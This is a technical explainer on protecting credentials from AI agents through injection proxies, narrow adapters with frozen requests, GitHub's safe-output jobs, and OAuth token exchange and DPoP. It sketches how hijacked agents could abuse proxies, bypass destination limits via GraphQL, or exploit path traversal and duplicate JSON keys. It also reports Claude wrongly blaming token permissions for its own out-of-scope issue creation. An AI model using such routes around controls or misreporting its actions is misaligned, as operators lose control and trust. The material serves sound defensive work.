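Knowing that a design uses an environment variable is therefore not enough to tell whether it is safe. An operator can check by printing the variable inside the sandbox and trying its value from another machine. If the outside service accepts the value, the agent has the real key, and a proxy elsewhere in the design does not protect that key.

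### Where substitution fails

Swapping one string for another works when a program sends its key unchanged in a web request, but causes problems with other programs and services. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says that most command-line programs that send their key unchanged in this way are compatible, including Notion's and Sentry's.

**Signed requests.** Amazon's cloud services use a scheme called Signature Version 4, in which the secret key never travels at all. The program uses the secret to compute a signature for each request. The calculation relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key with a message to produce a short code that nobody can compute without the key:

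```
signing key = HMAC(HMAC(HMAC(HMAC("AWS4" + secret, date), region), service), "aws4_request")
signature   = HMAC(signing key, algorithm + time + scope + hash of the request)
```

Amazon can derive the same signing key, so it recalculates the signature and compares it with the one in the request. If a program in the sandbox has only a placeholder, it computes its signature from the placeholder. The request then reaches the proxy with a signature that Amazon will reject and no placeholder for the proxy to replace. Anthropic warns developers about this problem. The keys that Claude sent out in Anthropic's phishing exercise were for Amazon's cloud, so simple substitution would not have worked for them.

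The proxy can instead discard the signature and compute a new one with the real secret. To do so, it must put the request in Amazon's standard form, including the order of the headers and the encoding of special characters, because any difference changes the hash. It also needs code specific to this signing scheme. In May 2026, Docker's *Credentials* listed Amazon's model-hosting service, Bedrock, among the services its proxy could authenticate to. Docker's later lists omit Bedrock without explanation.

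Software for SSH, a protocol for logging in to other machines, has long kept private keys away from the programs that need signatures. A helper on the developer's computer holds the key and signs whatever programs send it. Docker lets programs in the sandbox use this helper, so they can get signatures but cannot copy the key. But a hijacked agent can still get signatures for its own purposes while the sandbox has access to the helper.

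**Programs that bypass the proxy.** The usual way to send a program's traffic through a proxy is to set the `HTTP_PROXY` environment variable, which some programs ignore. If the sandbox has another way out, their requests leave with the placeholder instead of the real key, and the service rejects them. The key is safe, but the agent cannot do its work, and it has a route out that nobody is checking. Loganathan says that LangSmith redirects traffic at the network level for this reason, so programs cannot bypass the proxy.

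Redirecting a program's traffic through a proxy doesn't always work. A program with its own list of trusted certificates may reject the proxy's certificate, and a program that checks the format of its key at startup may reject the placeholder. Some programs don't use web requests, and a proxy may not carry their traffic. For example, the proxy described in Anthropic's *How agent identity works*, which serves Claude in Slack channels, carries only HTTP and HTTPS, so SSH connections and native database protocols can't pass through it.

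**Responses that contain secrets.** A service may return the key to the sandbox, for instance in an error message that repeats the request's headers. When Docker's proxy has inserted a custom secret into a request, it masks the secret's plain, base64, percent-encoded and JSON-escaped forms in the response. The proxy also blocks partial responses to these requests. Docker warns that a service could transform the secret in other ways, such as splitting it between two fields, and that the proxy doesn't inspect WebSocket messages. NVIDIA's proxy does not alter responses.

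Many services exchange a permanent secret for a temporary token, which masking the original secret does not hide. If a program in the sandbox performs the exchange, Anthropic's proxy replaces the placeholder in the outgoing request with the real secret, and the service returns a new token that the sandbox can read. Anthropic advises developers to perform the exchange themselves and put the resulting token in the vault. LangSmith's proxy can instead fetch the credential from a developer's own server, and it rejects the agent's request if that server fails to respond properly.

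### A test of one vault

Vendors mostly describe how these systems are meant to work. Kenney and colleagues tested one on 27 September 2026, though it was their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault. They ran code inside the vault's sandbox and tried to find or misdirect a credential.

Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments, each with one connector, which is the vault's record of how to reach and authenticate to an outside service. One connector was for GitHub and the other was for FRED, a database of economic statistics run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The researchers made 16 probes in seven categories and wrote down the expected result of each beforehand.

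The positive control was a request to GitHub for the details of the logged-in user. GitHub returned them although the code had supplied no credential, so the vault must have added one. For the negative controls, the code contacted OpenAI's API and three echo services, which send back whatever they receive. The echoes contained no credential, and OpenAI's API returned an error for missing authentication. The positive control is needed to interpret these results, because no credential would leak if the sandbox had no network connection or if the vault never attached one.

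The code also searched the sandbox. None of its 20 environment variables had a suspicious name or contained a string in a recognised credential format, and none of 12 common locations for credential files existed. The code tried two internal addresses that programs on Amazon's and Google's clouds can use to fetch the machine's credentials, and neither responded within six seconds. Kenney and colleagues point out that a timeout shows only that the code couldn't reach the address during that run.

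All 16 probes had the expected security outcome, but the FRED connector did not work. FRED requires its key as a query parameter, but the vault was set up to send it in a header, so FRED returned an error saying the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues scored security separately from function, so the failure does not count against the 16. They treat the failure as a useful negative result because it shows that storing a key centrally does not ensure that it is configured correctly.

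The failure also weakens the evidence from the FRED experiment. In the GitHub experiment, the credential's absence from the echoes is informative because the vault was shown to be attaching a credential to requests for GitHub. No comparable evidence shows that the vault attached the FRED key to any request, so that key's absence from the echoes is less informative. In effect, the positive evidence comes only from the GitHub connector, on one day.

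Kenney and colleagues' study involved no attacker or hijacked model. They did not test redirects, the capture of refreshed tokens, or a destination that an attacker had taken over, and they did not verify how the vault encrypts secrets or isolates customers from one another. They call the study a functional check, not a certification.

Their estimated risk scores, out of 25, cover more ground than the probes. The last column shows how far the experiments bear on each.

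| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault | Did the experiments test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 | No |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 | No |
| A key goes to the wrong destination | 20 | 4 | Yes, for a few destinations |
| The agent finds a key in its environment | 20 | 4 | Yes, in common locations and formats |
| A connector has excessive privileges | 20 | 15 | No |
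| An attacker replays a long-lived token | 20 | 8 | No |
| Logs or error messages leak a key | 16 | 8 | No |
| Somebody misconfigures a connector | 9 | 6 | By accident, with FRED |

The experiments directly tested two threats, which are among those with the greatest estimated improvement and are the ones a proxy most clearly addresses. For pasted secrets, Kenney and colleagues also recommend software that detects and blocks keys in chat messages. They suggest testing a system with a vault against an established set of prompt-injection attacks, which would replace some of the estimates with measurements.

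### The proxy as a confused deputy

The main objection to credential injection is that an agent can get the proxy to misuse its authority, as a user did with Hardy's compiler. Thakker calls a proxy that attaches credentials to any request "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". An attacker who controls the agent can issue refunds without having the payment key if the proxy adds the key to whatever refund request the agent sends.

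The proxy also collects many secrets in one place. On 1 June 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, disclosed detecting unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their applications, and advised those affected to replace them. Kenney and colleagues cite the case but caution that it does not show the intruder took or used every secret. The October 2026 break-in at Railway is a clearer example, because the attacker decrypted customers' secrets.

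How much this matters depends on the design. The keychain behind Docker's proxy holds one developer's secrets, most of which would have been on that computer anyway. A hosted vault holds many customers' secrets, so one flaw can expose them all. In exchange, the operator has one system to protect instead of a key in every sandbox, and can replace a key everywhere at once. Anthropic, for example, applies credential changes and deletions to running sessions without a restart. This trade-off seems worthwhile for keys that would otherwise sit next to code written by a model. It is much less attractive for a company that would have to give a powerful key to a vendor it had no other reason to trust.

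Thakker accepts the objection and still recommends a proxy, with conditions:

- **Each agent has its own identity.** If all agents share one credential behind the proxy, the logs cannot show which of them acted. With separate identities, the proxy can give each agent only the credentials its job requires, and an operator can cut off one without stopping the rest. But an identity establishes which agent sent a request, not whose text prompted it. A support agent that has just read a hostile email is still the support agent.
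- **Each credential has a list of destinations.** This prevents the proxy from sending a key to an attacker's server. It does nothing about harmful requests to the right server, such as the deletion at PocketOS, which went to Railway's own API.
- **The vault and the agent run on separate hosts.** Thakker says that a vault on the agent's own host has only moved the secret. Docker's design puts both on one computer and relies on the virtual machine between them, which is a stronger barrier than a file permission but weaker than a separate computer. Separation protects the stored key and has no effect on what the agent can ask the proxy to do with it.

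*Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*, a developer's account of one deployment, shows how restricting an agent's requests by destination can fail. The agent, Claude, had a GitHub token meant for two repositories. The restrictions blocked access to a third repository through the usual GitHub API, which includes the repository's name in the address. But Claude created an issue in that repository through GitHub's other API, GraphQL, where every request goes to the same address and the instructions are in the request body.

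Claude wrongly blamed the token's permissions for this. GitHub lets any authenticated user open an issue in any public repository, so even a correctly restricted token allowed it. An agent that had read private code could have published that code in an issue on a host the operator had approved, using a credential the agent never saw. The proxy would have had to read the request body and understand GitHub's operations to tell that request from a legitimate one.

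## How adapters and action runners carry out a request

A proxy can keep a key secret from an agent, but a hijacked agent can still do anything the key allows through the proxy. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes the security design of the company's coding agents, gives the mild example of an agent that has no secrets but could still overwhelm a project's maintainers with pointless bug reports and proposed changes.

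An adapter reduces the agent's power by offering a few operations instead of the whole API. In August 2026, the network company Cloudflare published Silverlock's design, *The Agent Access Model*. Silverlock observes that much current work tries to make each access decision smarter, and proposes instead to "make the agent's capability smaller, so there is less to judge".

### A refund through a general tool and a narrow one

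An invented example shows the difference. A European shop has a customer-support agent that may refund orders, up to €100 at a time. The developer could give the agent a general tool for web requests, `http_request(method, url, body)`, and let a proxy add the payment key. A hijacked agent could then send any of these:

| Request to the payment company | Effect |
|---|---|
| `POST /v1/refunds` with €4,000 and a new bank account in the body | The attacker receives €4,000 |
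| `PATCH /v1/merchant` with a new payout account in the body | The attacker receives the shop's future takings |
| `GET /v1/customers` | The agent receives the customer list and can pass it on |

The operator could tell the proxy to add the key only to requests for `/v1/refunds`. This would stop the change of payout account and the download of the customer list, but not the €4,000 refund, because that request goes to the permitted address and only its body is wrong.

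The developer could instead offer `issue_refund(order_id, amount)`, with this schema:

```
{ "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of an order. Amount in cents.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4,8}$" },
      "amount": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 10000 }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
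    "additionalProperties": false } }
```

The order number may contain only digits. The amount is a whole number of cents, which avoids rounding errors, and its maximum of 10,000 is the €100 cap. The last line rejects any call with an extra field, such as a bank account. The adapter supplies everything else the payment company needs:

| Value in the payment request | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
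| Order | The model |
| Amount | The model, up to €100 |
| Type of operation | The adapter's code, which can only make refunds |
| Merchant account | The adapter's settings |
| Currency | The adapter's settings, always euros |
| Recipient | The order record, which identifies the card that paid |

The adapter's code runs inside an action runner on a separate machine from the agent's sandbox. Suppose the model calls `issue_refund("5307", 4000)` to return €40:

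1. **Validate.** The runner checks the arguments against the schema. The model has already seen the schema, but it can still produce arguments that break it.
2. **Resolve references.** The runner looks up order 5307 in the shop's database and finds the original payment and the card. If the order doesn't exist, it stops.
3. **Build the frozen request.** The runner combines the model's two values with the values from the settings and the order record. Nothing may change the result from this point on.
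4. **Submit it to the policy.** Separate rules permit or refuse the frozen request, for instance by checking whether the shop has already refunded the order.
5. **Execute it.** If the policy permits the request, the runner adds the payment key and sends it.
6. **Filter the response.** The payment company's reply may include the customer's billing address or the shop's balance. The runner keeps only the fields that the agent needs.
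7. **Return the result.** The model receives the outcome and a reference.

The frozen request contains no credential, so the policy and the logs never handle the key:

```
{ "operation": "refund",
  "merchant_account": "shop-eu-01",
  "order": "5307",
  "payment": "pay_6f20",
  "recipient": "card_93b1",
  "amount": 4000,
  "currency": "EUR" }
```

The model gets back much less than the payment company sent:

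```
{ "status": "refunded", "reference": "rf_8c41d07e" }
```

Filtering the response protects private data and removes a route for prompt injection. For example, if the payment company's records include a note the customer wrote, a hostile instruction in that note never reaches the model.

A hijacked agent can no longer choose the recipient or change the payout account, because `issue_refund` has no field for either. It can still refund orders that shouldn't be refunded. If an attacker names a stranger's order, the stranger gets the money, so the attacker gains little, but the shop still loses up to €100. The cap applies to each call separately, so only a rule that takes earlier calls into account can stop a hundred refunds of €100.

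The shop can further limit the agent's power by changing which operations it offers during a task. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving an agent only the tools for its current step. In the paper's example, an agent that calculates a total and then emails it has no access to the email tool during the calculation. Similarly, the shop's runner could withhold `issue_refund` until the agent has opened a customer's complaint.

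### Why the request has to be frozen

The term comes from Silverlock's model, in which the adapter "constructs and freezes the complete request representation". The representation includes the operation, the resource, the recipient, the tenant (the customer organisation whose data is involved) and any arguments that affect the scope of the action. A separate access engine authorises this representation, and the adapter then executes it. If the adapter executed a different one, it would carry out a request that the engine had not authorised.

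One way to get a mismatch is to parse the arguments twice. Suppose the shop's runner did not build a frozen request, and the model produced these arguments:

```
{ "order_id": "5307", "amount": 4000, "amount": 400000 }
```

The JSON format does not specify what a program should do when a name appears twice. Many programs keep the last value, and some keep the first. If a refund request listed the amount first as €40 and then as €4,000, a policy service that kept the first value would approve a refund of €40. If the runner then passed the original text to a component that kept the last value and relied on the earlier check, the shop would pay €4,000. A runner avoids this problem if it parses the text once and builds the outgoing request from the parsed values, because the policy service then checks the same amount that the payment company receives.

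Resolving an identifier too late causes a similar mismatch. Suppose the policy approves a refund for "order 5307", and the runner looks up the card only when it is about to pay. An attacker who has broken into the customer's account could replace the card between the two steps, and the refund would go to a card that was never checked against the policy. The longer a request waits, for instance for a person's approval, the more time the attacker has to replace the card.

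File names and labels such as "latest version" have the same weakness, since the content they refer to can change while the name doesn't. In an example from UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build*, an agent's request to publish a quiz includes a digest of the questions. The digest is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if anyone edits the text. A digest of the whole frozen request can also tie a person's approval to that exact request.

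A request that cannot change can become out of date while it waits. For example, a clerk might refund an order by hand before the agent's refund for it runs. The slides recommend checking the important facts again immediately before execution, including whether the resolved recipients are still the same. This check cannot edit the frozen request, so if a fact has changed, the program cancels the request and prepares a new one. A clerk could still issue a refund in the short gap between the check and the agent's payment. Only the payment company can prevent that duplicate, by refusing to refund the same payment twice.

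Freezing is still necessary with a stronger token. DPoP, an internet standard, requires whoever uses a token to prove that they hold a particular cryptographic key, so a stolen token is useless by itself. Silverlock points out that the proof covers the request's method and address but not its body, query parameters or tool arguments. In the shop's case, it would cover `POST /v1/refunds` but not the amount or recipient.

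Silverlock describes his model as a reference architecture and reports no tests of it. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the model, because it calls for a programmable network and computing platform, which the company sells. Neither point much weakens the case for the frozen request, which rests on the logic that approving one request is no reason to send a different one. The model does not show how often real systems make this mistake.

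### Identifiers in place of free text

The shop's agent also has to tell the customer about the refund. With an operation such as `send_message(order_id, text)`, the adapter can take the recipient's address from the order, but the model still writes the text. A hijacked agent could include another customer's details or a link to a fake login page.

An attacker can still exploit an agent whose steps run in a fixed order. Del Rosario and colleagues describe an agent that plans to find a company report online, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can put a phishing message in the report, and the agent will send that message to the chief executive while following its plan exactly.

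The adapter can avoid free text by storing the content itself and giving the model an opaque identifier, a random string that reveals nothing about the record it refers to. In the shop's case, the reference `rf_8c41d07e` can serve this purpose:

1. When the refund succeeds, the runner stores the order, amount and date under the reference.
2. The model calls `send_refund_confirmation("rf_8c41d07e")`, which has no other arguments.
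3. The runner checks that the reference exists and belongs to the agent's current task.
4. The runner fills in a fixed message with the stored amount and date, and sends it to the address on the order.

The model can decide whether to send the confirmation but cannot choose its content. The reference resembles Hardy's capability, except that it works only within the task that produced it. Silverlock uses the same technique for a finance agent, whose operation for posting a summary accepts only an identifier that the server created.

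The protection depends on what the runner stores. If the runner saved a paragraph written by the model and returned an identifier, the model would still control the message. Silverlock acknowledges that information can leak through an output format that permits too much, and his finance summary contains only a status and numerical totals. Many support messages can't fit such a format, because customers ask questions that nobody anticipated. For those, the shop has to accept free text and restrict who receives it, or have an employee read it first.

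### Separate jobs for proposing and writing

A programming agent mainly produces free text, since code cannot be reduced to fields such as an order number and an amount. Developers can still prevent the agent from changing anything directly. The agent runs in a job with read-only access and proposes a change, which a separate job with write access checks and applies.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, documents this arrangement in detail for a product called Agentic Workflows. The product runs agents inside GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when something happens in a project, such as a user reporting a bug. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, dates the general release to 28 October 2026. A project's maintainer describes the task in plain English and lists the permitted operations, which GitHub calls safe outputs,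 in the same file:

```
safe-outputs:
  create-issue:
    title-prefix: "[ai] "
    labels: [automation]
    max: 3
```

An issue is an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks. With these settings, the agent can propose up to three issues, writing a title and description for each. The prefix marks the issues as the work of an AI, and the label comes from the settings.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes how an agent's request becomes a change. The agent has a read-only token. When it calls `create_issue`, a small server checks the arguments against a schema and adds the request to a file. After the agent finishes, GitHub's storage system transfers the file to another job, which has permission to create issues. Before that job runs, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, a separate job scans the agent's output for prompt injection, leaked secrets and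 malicious code.

The writing job then processes the requests in a fixed order:

| Stage | What the job does | If there is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Checks the arguments again | Rejects the request |
| Limits | Counts the requests of each type | Rejects the whole batch |
| Text | Removes dangerous content | Rejects text that it cannot make safe |
| Links | Compares web addresses with a list, if the maintainer has set one | Removes unlisted addresses |
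| Project | Checks that the request concerns this project, or another that the maintainer has listed | Rejects the request |
| References | Replaces temporary identifiers with real issue numbers | Rejects the request |
| Execution | Calls GitHub's API | Reports the error |

The agent may want to refer to an issue that GitHub hasn't created yet, so it uses a temporary identifier beginning with `aw_`, which the writing job later replaces with the final number. This departs from Silverlock's rule, because the job checks the project before it knows that number. The danger seems small where the identifier refers to an issue that the same run proposed. For operations on existing issues, the specification requires the job to abort if the target it finds differs from the authorised one, unless the maintainer has let the agent choose any target.

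Because of this separation, the agent never sees the result of its request. In the specification's sample code, the small server returns "success" as soon as it has recorded a request, although the writing job may later refuse it. The agent could therefore finish by announcing an issue that is never created. SSW, a software consultancy, notes that a step that depends on the result of a write has to go into a separate workflow. The shop's runner instead executes the refund while the agent waits, so the agent can correct a mistyped order number. However, each refund has to be judged under the policy before the agent's next request is known.

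GitHub claims that even a fully compromised agent cannot directly modify the project, but the agent can still propose harmful code that a maintainer accepts. In the specification, GitHub also acknowledges that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content while staying within its limits. GitHub rates the effectiveness of many of the defences, often as "High", but these ratings are its own judgements.

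The protection also depends on the maintainer's settings. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists cautious defaults, such as one new issue per run and comments only on the item that started the workflow. Some settings restrict the agent less than they seem to. A maintainer can name the organisation in which the agent creates project boards, but the agent can override this default. The shop's adapter, by contrast, doesn't let the model override the merchant account. If a maintainer lets the agent remove labels without listing which ones, it can remove any label.

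A maintainer can also bypass the arrangement. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that the protections do not cover custom jobs or write permissions that a maintainer grants directly.

### What adapters cost

Each external system needs its own adapter, and each operation needs a schema, code and tests, which someone has to update when the external system changes. GitHub's list of safe outputs, for example, contains about thirty types of operation for a single service. A small adapter can be simple, though. A reply in *How should AI agents safely execute real API actions?* recommends ordinary code in a tool function on the developer's own server. That is enough for a shop with one refund operation, provided the function runs where the agent's shell cannot read its key.

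The shop's agent is less flexible without the general web tool. It cannot offer a voucher, exchange an item or refund a customer whose card has expired, but with that tool it might have found a way to do all three. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for agents that must follow a fixed plan, where rigidity helps security but becomes a fault when the plan is wrong.

An agent that meets such a limit should be able to report it. GitHub's safe outputs include an operation for this, `missing-tool`, which changes nothing in the project. The reports can show a developer which operations to add, but a frequent request is not necessarily legitimate. Silverlock warns that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine.

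**Adapters that are too broad.** Developers can avoid both drawbacks by writing one operation that does everything, but such an operation provides little protection. An operation called `run_sql(query)` hides the database password but accepts any command in SQL, the language most databases use. The agent can still read or delete whatever the password allows.

Permitting only queries that begin with `SELECT`, the command for reading data, is unreliable because such a query can still read every customer's record and, in some databases, call functions that change data. The database can enforce a read-only account more reliably than the adapter can inspect queries, and an operation such as `find_orders(customer_id)` limits the agent even further.

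An operation can also have a narrow purpose and still disclose private information. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes how researchers got an agent to publish private material through an operation that could only post comments.

The runner holds the key and accepts input from an agent that an attacker may control, so a bug in the runner's code can be serious. Suppose the shop's runner fetched payment details by adding the order number to the address `/v1/orders/`. If the schema allowed any text, a hijacked agent could give `../merchant` as the order number. Many programs would simplify the resulting address to `/v1/merchant`, and the runner would send an authenticated request to a part of the API that the developer never meant to offer. The rule that order numbers contain only digits prevents this.

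GitHub's specification describes a less obvious case. When the agent proposes a code change, trusted software with a GitHub token has to find the right copy of the project in a workspace where the agent can write. A hijacked agent could plant a directory there that appears to belong to another project, misleading the software the way a file name misled Hardy's compiler. It could also plant settings that make Git run the attacker's commands in the process that holds the token.

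GitHub's software first checks a list of directories it made before the agent started. If it has to search, it uses a single Git command that reads the settings without running anything. GitHub acknowledges that a planted directory could still change which files the software uploads to a permitted project. In this passage, the server that records the agent's requests also receives the token, which fits poorly with the specification's overall design, where that server has no access to GitHub's API.

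Such faults occur in practice. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), the researcher Elad Meged traces successful attacks on three vendors' coding agents to decisions in the harness and describes prompt injection as only the means of delivering the attacks.

These cases support Anderson's requirement that trusted code be small enough to test completely. `issue_refund` nearly meets this requirement because it has two arguments and one effect. An adapter with hundreds of operations doesn't meet it, nor does one that tries to recognise every dangerous SQL query. Applying least privilege to the runner's own key limits the damage from a bug. If the key only permits refunds, a request to change the payout account fails even if a faulty adapter lets it through.

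## Whose authority a request carries

When the shop's action runner receives `issue_refund("5307", 4000)`, it can identify the support agent as the sender, but not the person the agent is acting for. A clerk, a trainee and a customer can all give the agent instructions, and the shop would not let each of them refund the same orders. To apply the right limits, the runner needs the person's identity in a form that the agent cannot fabricate.

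### Three ways to identify an agent

Suppose Dana, a support clerk, asks the agent to deal with a complaint. The agent can borrow Dana's login, use its own account, or act under its own identity with a token that also names Dana. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the internet standard for trading one token for another, calls the first option impersonation and the third delegation. Under impersonation, the receiving service cannot tell the agent from Dana within the rights the token covers.

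| | Borrowed login | Account of its own | Own identity, on Dana's behalf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the service sees | Dana | The support agent | Dana, with the support agent acting for her |
| What the agent may do | Whatever Dana may do, or a part of it | The same for everyone who uses the agent | What both Dana and the agent may do, if the service checks both |
| What the log shows | Dana refunded the order | The agent refunded the order | The agent refunded the order for Dana |
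| What happens when Dana leaves | The agent loses its access | Nothing changes | The agent can still act for other clerks |

A borrowed login is the easiest to set up, because every service already accepts it. Jones and colleagues note that an impersonation token can have a limited scope or lifetime, or work only once, so the agent doesn't have to get all of Dana's rights. But nobody can tell from the service's log whether Dana or the agent made a mistaken refund.

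### When an account of its own is enough

There is a good argument for giving the agent only a separate account with few permissions. The operator can review those permissions in one place and close the account without locking anyone out. The permissions don't grow when Dana is promoted. This works with any service that issues keys, and the agent's software never handles Dana's tokens.

This is enough if everyone who can instruct the agent or read its output already has at least the account's rights. Delegation would then add complexity but little protection. For example, a nightly job that counts unshipped orders serves only the warehouse manager, so no other user's rights matter. A team whose members all have the same permissions can also share an agent this way.

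A single account for the agent is not enough when its users have different rights. The account must then have every permission that any user needs, so a trainee can ask the agent for a refund that only Dana is allowed to make, and the account's permissions will allow it. Hardy's compiler had the same fault. The service's log names only the agent, so nobody can tell from it afterwards who asked for the refund.

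The operator can fix this without changing the account. Before using the payment key, the runner looks up the rights of the person who started the session, refuses anything that person may not do, and records both names. The payment company still sees a single account, which is often unavoidable because it knows nothing about the shop's staff. But the runner needs reliable evidence of the person's identity. If the agent supplies the name as an argument, such as `user: "dana"`, a hijacked agent can supply any name.

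### The intersection rule

Once the runner knows who is involved, it can work out what to allow. Four parties have a say, and the request should go ahead only if all of them would permit it:

```
effective authority = T ∩ U ∩ A ∩ R

T = what the template for this task allows
U = what the user may do
A = what the agent service may do
R = what the owner of the resource permits
```

The symbol ∩ means intersection, the items that appear in every set. For Dana's complaint, the sets might be:

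```
T = { read, refund, message, cancel, voucher }
U = { read, refund, message, address, voucher }
A = { read, refund, message, address, cancel }
R = { read, refund, address, cancel, voucher }

T ∩ U ∩ A ∩ R = { read, refund }
```

Each set rules out at least one action. Changing a customer's address is not part of handling a complaint. Dana may not cancel orders, and the agent service has no access to the voucher system. The team that owns the shop's mailbox has turned off automated messages for the week. The agent can therefore only read the order and refund it.

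In practice, each item has to be an operation on a particular resource, such as "refund order 5307". Suppose Dana may read orders 5307 and 5308 but refund only 5307. If the policy keeps separate lists of operations and orders, `{read, refund}` and `{5307, 5308}`, they don't record that Dana may not refund 5308. Token standards make this mistake easy. Jones and colleagues write that a client that asks for several scopes at several services is asking for every scope at every one of those services.

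The rule also needs some care when the agent acts for its operator. If the operating system had intersected the rights of Hardy's compiler with the user's for every write, the billing file would have survived, but the compiler could not have recorded its usage statistics. The runner should apply the user's rights when it acts for the user, and its own rights when it writes its own records. A customer who writes to the agent also needs a suitable entry in U. She has no access to the payment system, but the shop can give her the right to request refunds on her own orders.

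The rule still lets through a permitted refund that rests on a forged complaint.

### Token exchange, step by step

A signed token can give the runner the names it needs. An authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, already gives Dana one when she logs in. In a token exchange, trusted software outside the agent's sandbox trades that login token for a narrower one:

1. Dana logs in, and the authorisation server issues a token that identifies her.
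2. The agent service has a token of its own, which identifies the support agent.
3. The trusted software sends both tokens to the authorisation server, with the address of the service it wants to call and the scope it wants.
4. The authorisation server checks the tokens and its own rules, and issues a new token.
5. The trusted software attaches the new token to the agent's request.

The essential parts of the exchange request are:

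```
grant_type    = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token = (Dana's token)
actor_token   = (the support agent's token)
resource      = https://refunds.shop.example
scope         = orders:read refunds:create
```

The new token is often a JSON Web Token, a signed piece of text that the recipient can check for changes. Decoded, it might contain:

```
{ "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
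  "sub": "dana@shop.example",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud": "https://refunds.shop.example",
  "scope": "orders:read refunds:create",
  "exp": 1791367500 }
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss`, issuer | The shop's authorisation server issued the token |
| `sub`, subject | The agent is acting for Dana |
| `act`, actor | The support agent is doing the acting |
| `aud`, audience | Only the refund runner should accept the token |
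| `scope` | The token covers reading orders and creating refunds |
| `exp`, expiry | The token stops working at 10:05 UTC on 7 October 2026 |

The runner verifies the signature, audience and expiry time, then applies the intersection rule to Dana and the support agent. The payment key remains a separate credential.

The standard leaves much of the security to whoever deploys it. If the request contains only Dana's token, the result can only be impersonation, because there is no actor to name. Even if the request contains both tokens, the authorisation server decides whether to name both parties. It can check the `may_act` field in Dana's token, which lists who may act for her, but that field is optional. Proof of identity from the software requesting the exchange is also optional. Jones and colleagues warn that without such proof, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

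Cancelling Dana's original token does not necessarily cancel the new one, either. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the two. A short lifetime limits how long the new token can still be used. The token in their main example lasts one minute, although another in the same document lasts an hour.

### Binding a token to a key

The token in the example is a bearer token, so a thief can use it until 10:05. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, explain how the standard prevents this. The software that requests the token first creates a pair of keys, one private and one public. The authorisation server ties the token to the public key. With every later request, the software sends a proof, a short message signed with the private key:

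```
{ "jti": "k93-ZpQ1",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://refunds.shop.example/refunds",
  "iat": 1791367320,
  "ath": "(hash of the token)" }
```

The proof contains a unique identifier, the request's method and address, the time, and a hash of the token. Its header contains the public key. The runner checks the signature, compares the method and address with those of the request it received, and confirms that the token is bound to that key. A thief who copies the token from a log cannot make a new proof without the private key.

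As Silverlock pointed out, the proof does not cover the query parameters or the body. Fett and colleagues left these and the other headers out deliberately, because programs can write the same web request in different ways, and a signature over all of it would often fail needlessly. Encryption protects the body between one machine and the next, but a compromised component that decrypts the request on the way could change €40 to €100 without invalidating the proof. Someone who obtains the token and a recent proof can also send them again to the same address with a different body, unless the runner rejects identifiers it has already accepted.

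This is a large gap for tool calls because an MCP server usually receives every call at one address, with the tool's name and arguments in the body. A proof sent with a request to read an order would also match a request to refund it. Developers can add fields to the proof, such as a hash of the frozen request, but the recipient has to know to check them.

DPoP also gives little protection against a hijacked agent. As with the SSH helper in Docker's sandbox, hostile code that can ask for signatures doesn't need to copy the key. Fett and colleagues add that such code can prepare proofs with future dates, unless the server requires each proof to include a fresh value it chose. An operator should therefore keep the signing key out of the sandbox, and cannot assume that Dana would want a request just because its proof is valid.

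### What MCP requires

The Model Context Protocol applies these standards to the connection between an agent's software, called the client, and a tool server. Its *Authorization* (2026), part of the 28 July revision, describes the usual sequence. The client first contacts the server without a token. The server rejects the request, lists the scopes required and points the client to its authorisation server. The user logs in there and approves the access, and the client receives a token that it must send with every later request.

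Two of the rules concern a token's audience. The client must name the server it will call when it asks for a token, and the server must reject any token that was not issued for it. Without this check, a malicious tool server could collect the tokens users send it and use them at another server.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds a rule against passing tokens through. Suppose the shop's refund runner is an MCP server that calls the payment company. The runner must not forward the client's token and needs a separate one from the payment company's authorisation server. If it forwarded the client's token, the payment company would have to accept tokens meant for somebody else, and couldn't tell from the token that the request had come through the runner.

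A further rule deals with a confused deputy problem in the login process. An MCP server may connect many clients to an outside service under a single registered name. Once a user has approved that name, the service may skip the approval prompt next time, even if the request comes from a different client. An attacker could register a client and exploit the earlier approval. The server must therefore get the user's consent for each newly registered client before sending the user to the outside service.

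MCP makes authorisation optional, and its authorisation rules cover only servers that clients reach over the web. A server that runs on the user's own machine should instead take its credentials from the environment, where an agent with a shell tool might read them. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet, more than 40% of which offered their tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers for flaws in their use of OAuth and found at least one in each.

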